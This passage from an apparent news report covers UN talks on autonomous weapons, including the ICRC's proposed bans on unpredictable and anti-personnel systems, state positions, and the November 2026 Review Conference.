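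On the last day, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the UN transcript. A country that buys drones abroad would still depend on its contract for the information its legal reviewers need.

### The Red Cross position and the November conference

Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under such a ban, a commander would have to be able to explain a weapon's effects, but not how a neural network works internally. The anti-radar weapon described earlier might meet this standard over empty desert but not near a port, where ships' radars can resemble its targets.

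In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC argued that the draft's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and its clause on the four qualities worked together. Both put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Within weeks, states removed the four terms and, according to 한겨레21, the ban as well.

The ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This would remove some of the judgments that are hardest to make from sensor data, such as whether a person is a fighter, is wounded or is trying to surrender. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An attack on the bus depends on information that may be out of date when the weapon arrives, but a tank usually remains a military objective.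 Software could still mistake a tractor for a tank, so commanders would still need to know its error rates.

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states that favour negotiating a binding treaty. Seventy of them are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a majority of its 128 members, but decisions there require consensus. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Austria warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

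The group asked the convention's Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, to endorse its elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. The group's report leaves open the nature of any instrument, including whether it would be legally binding.
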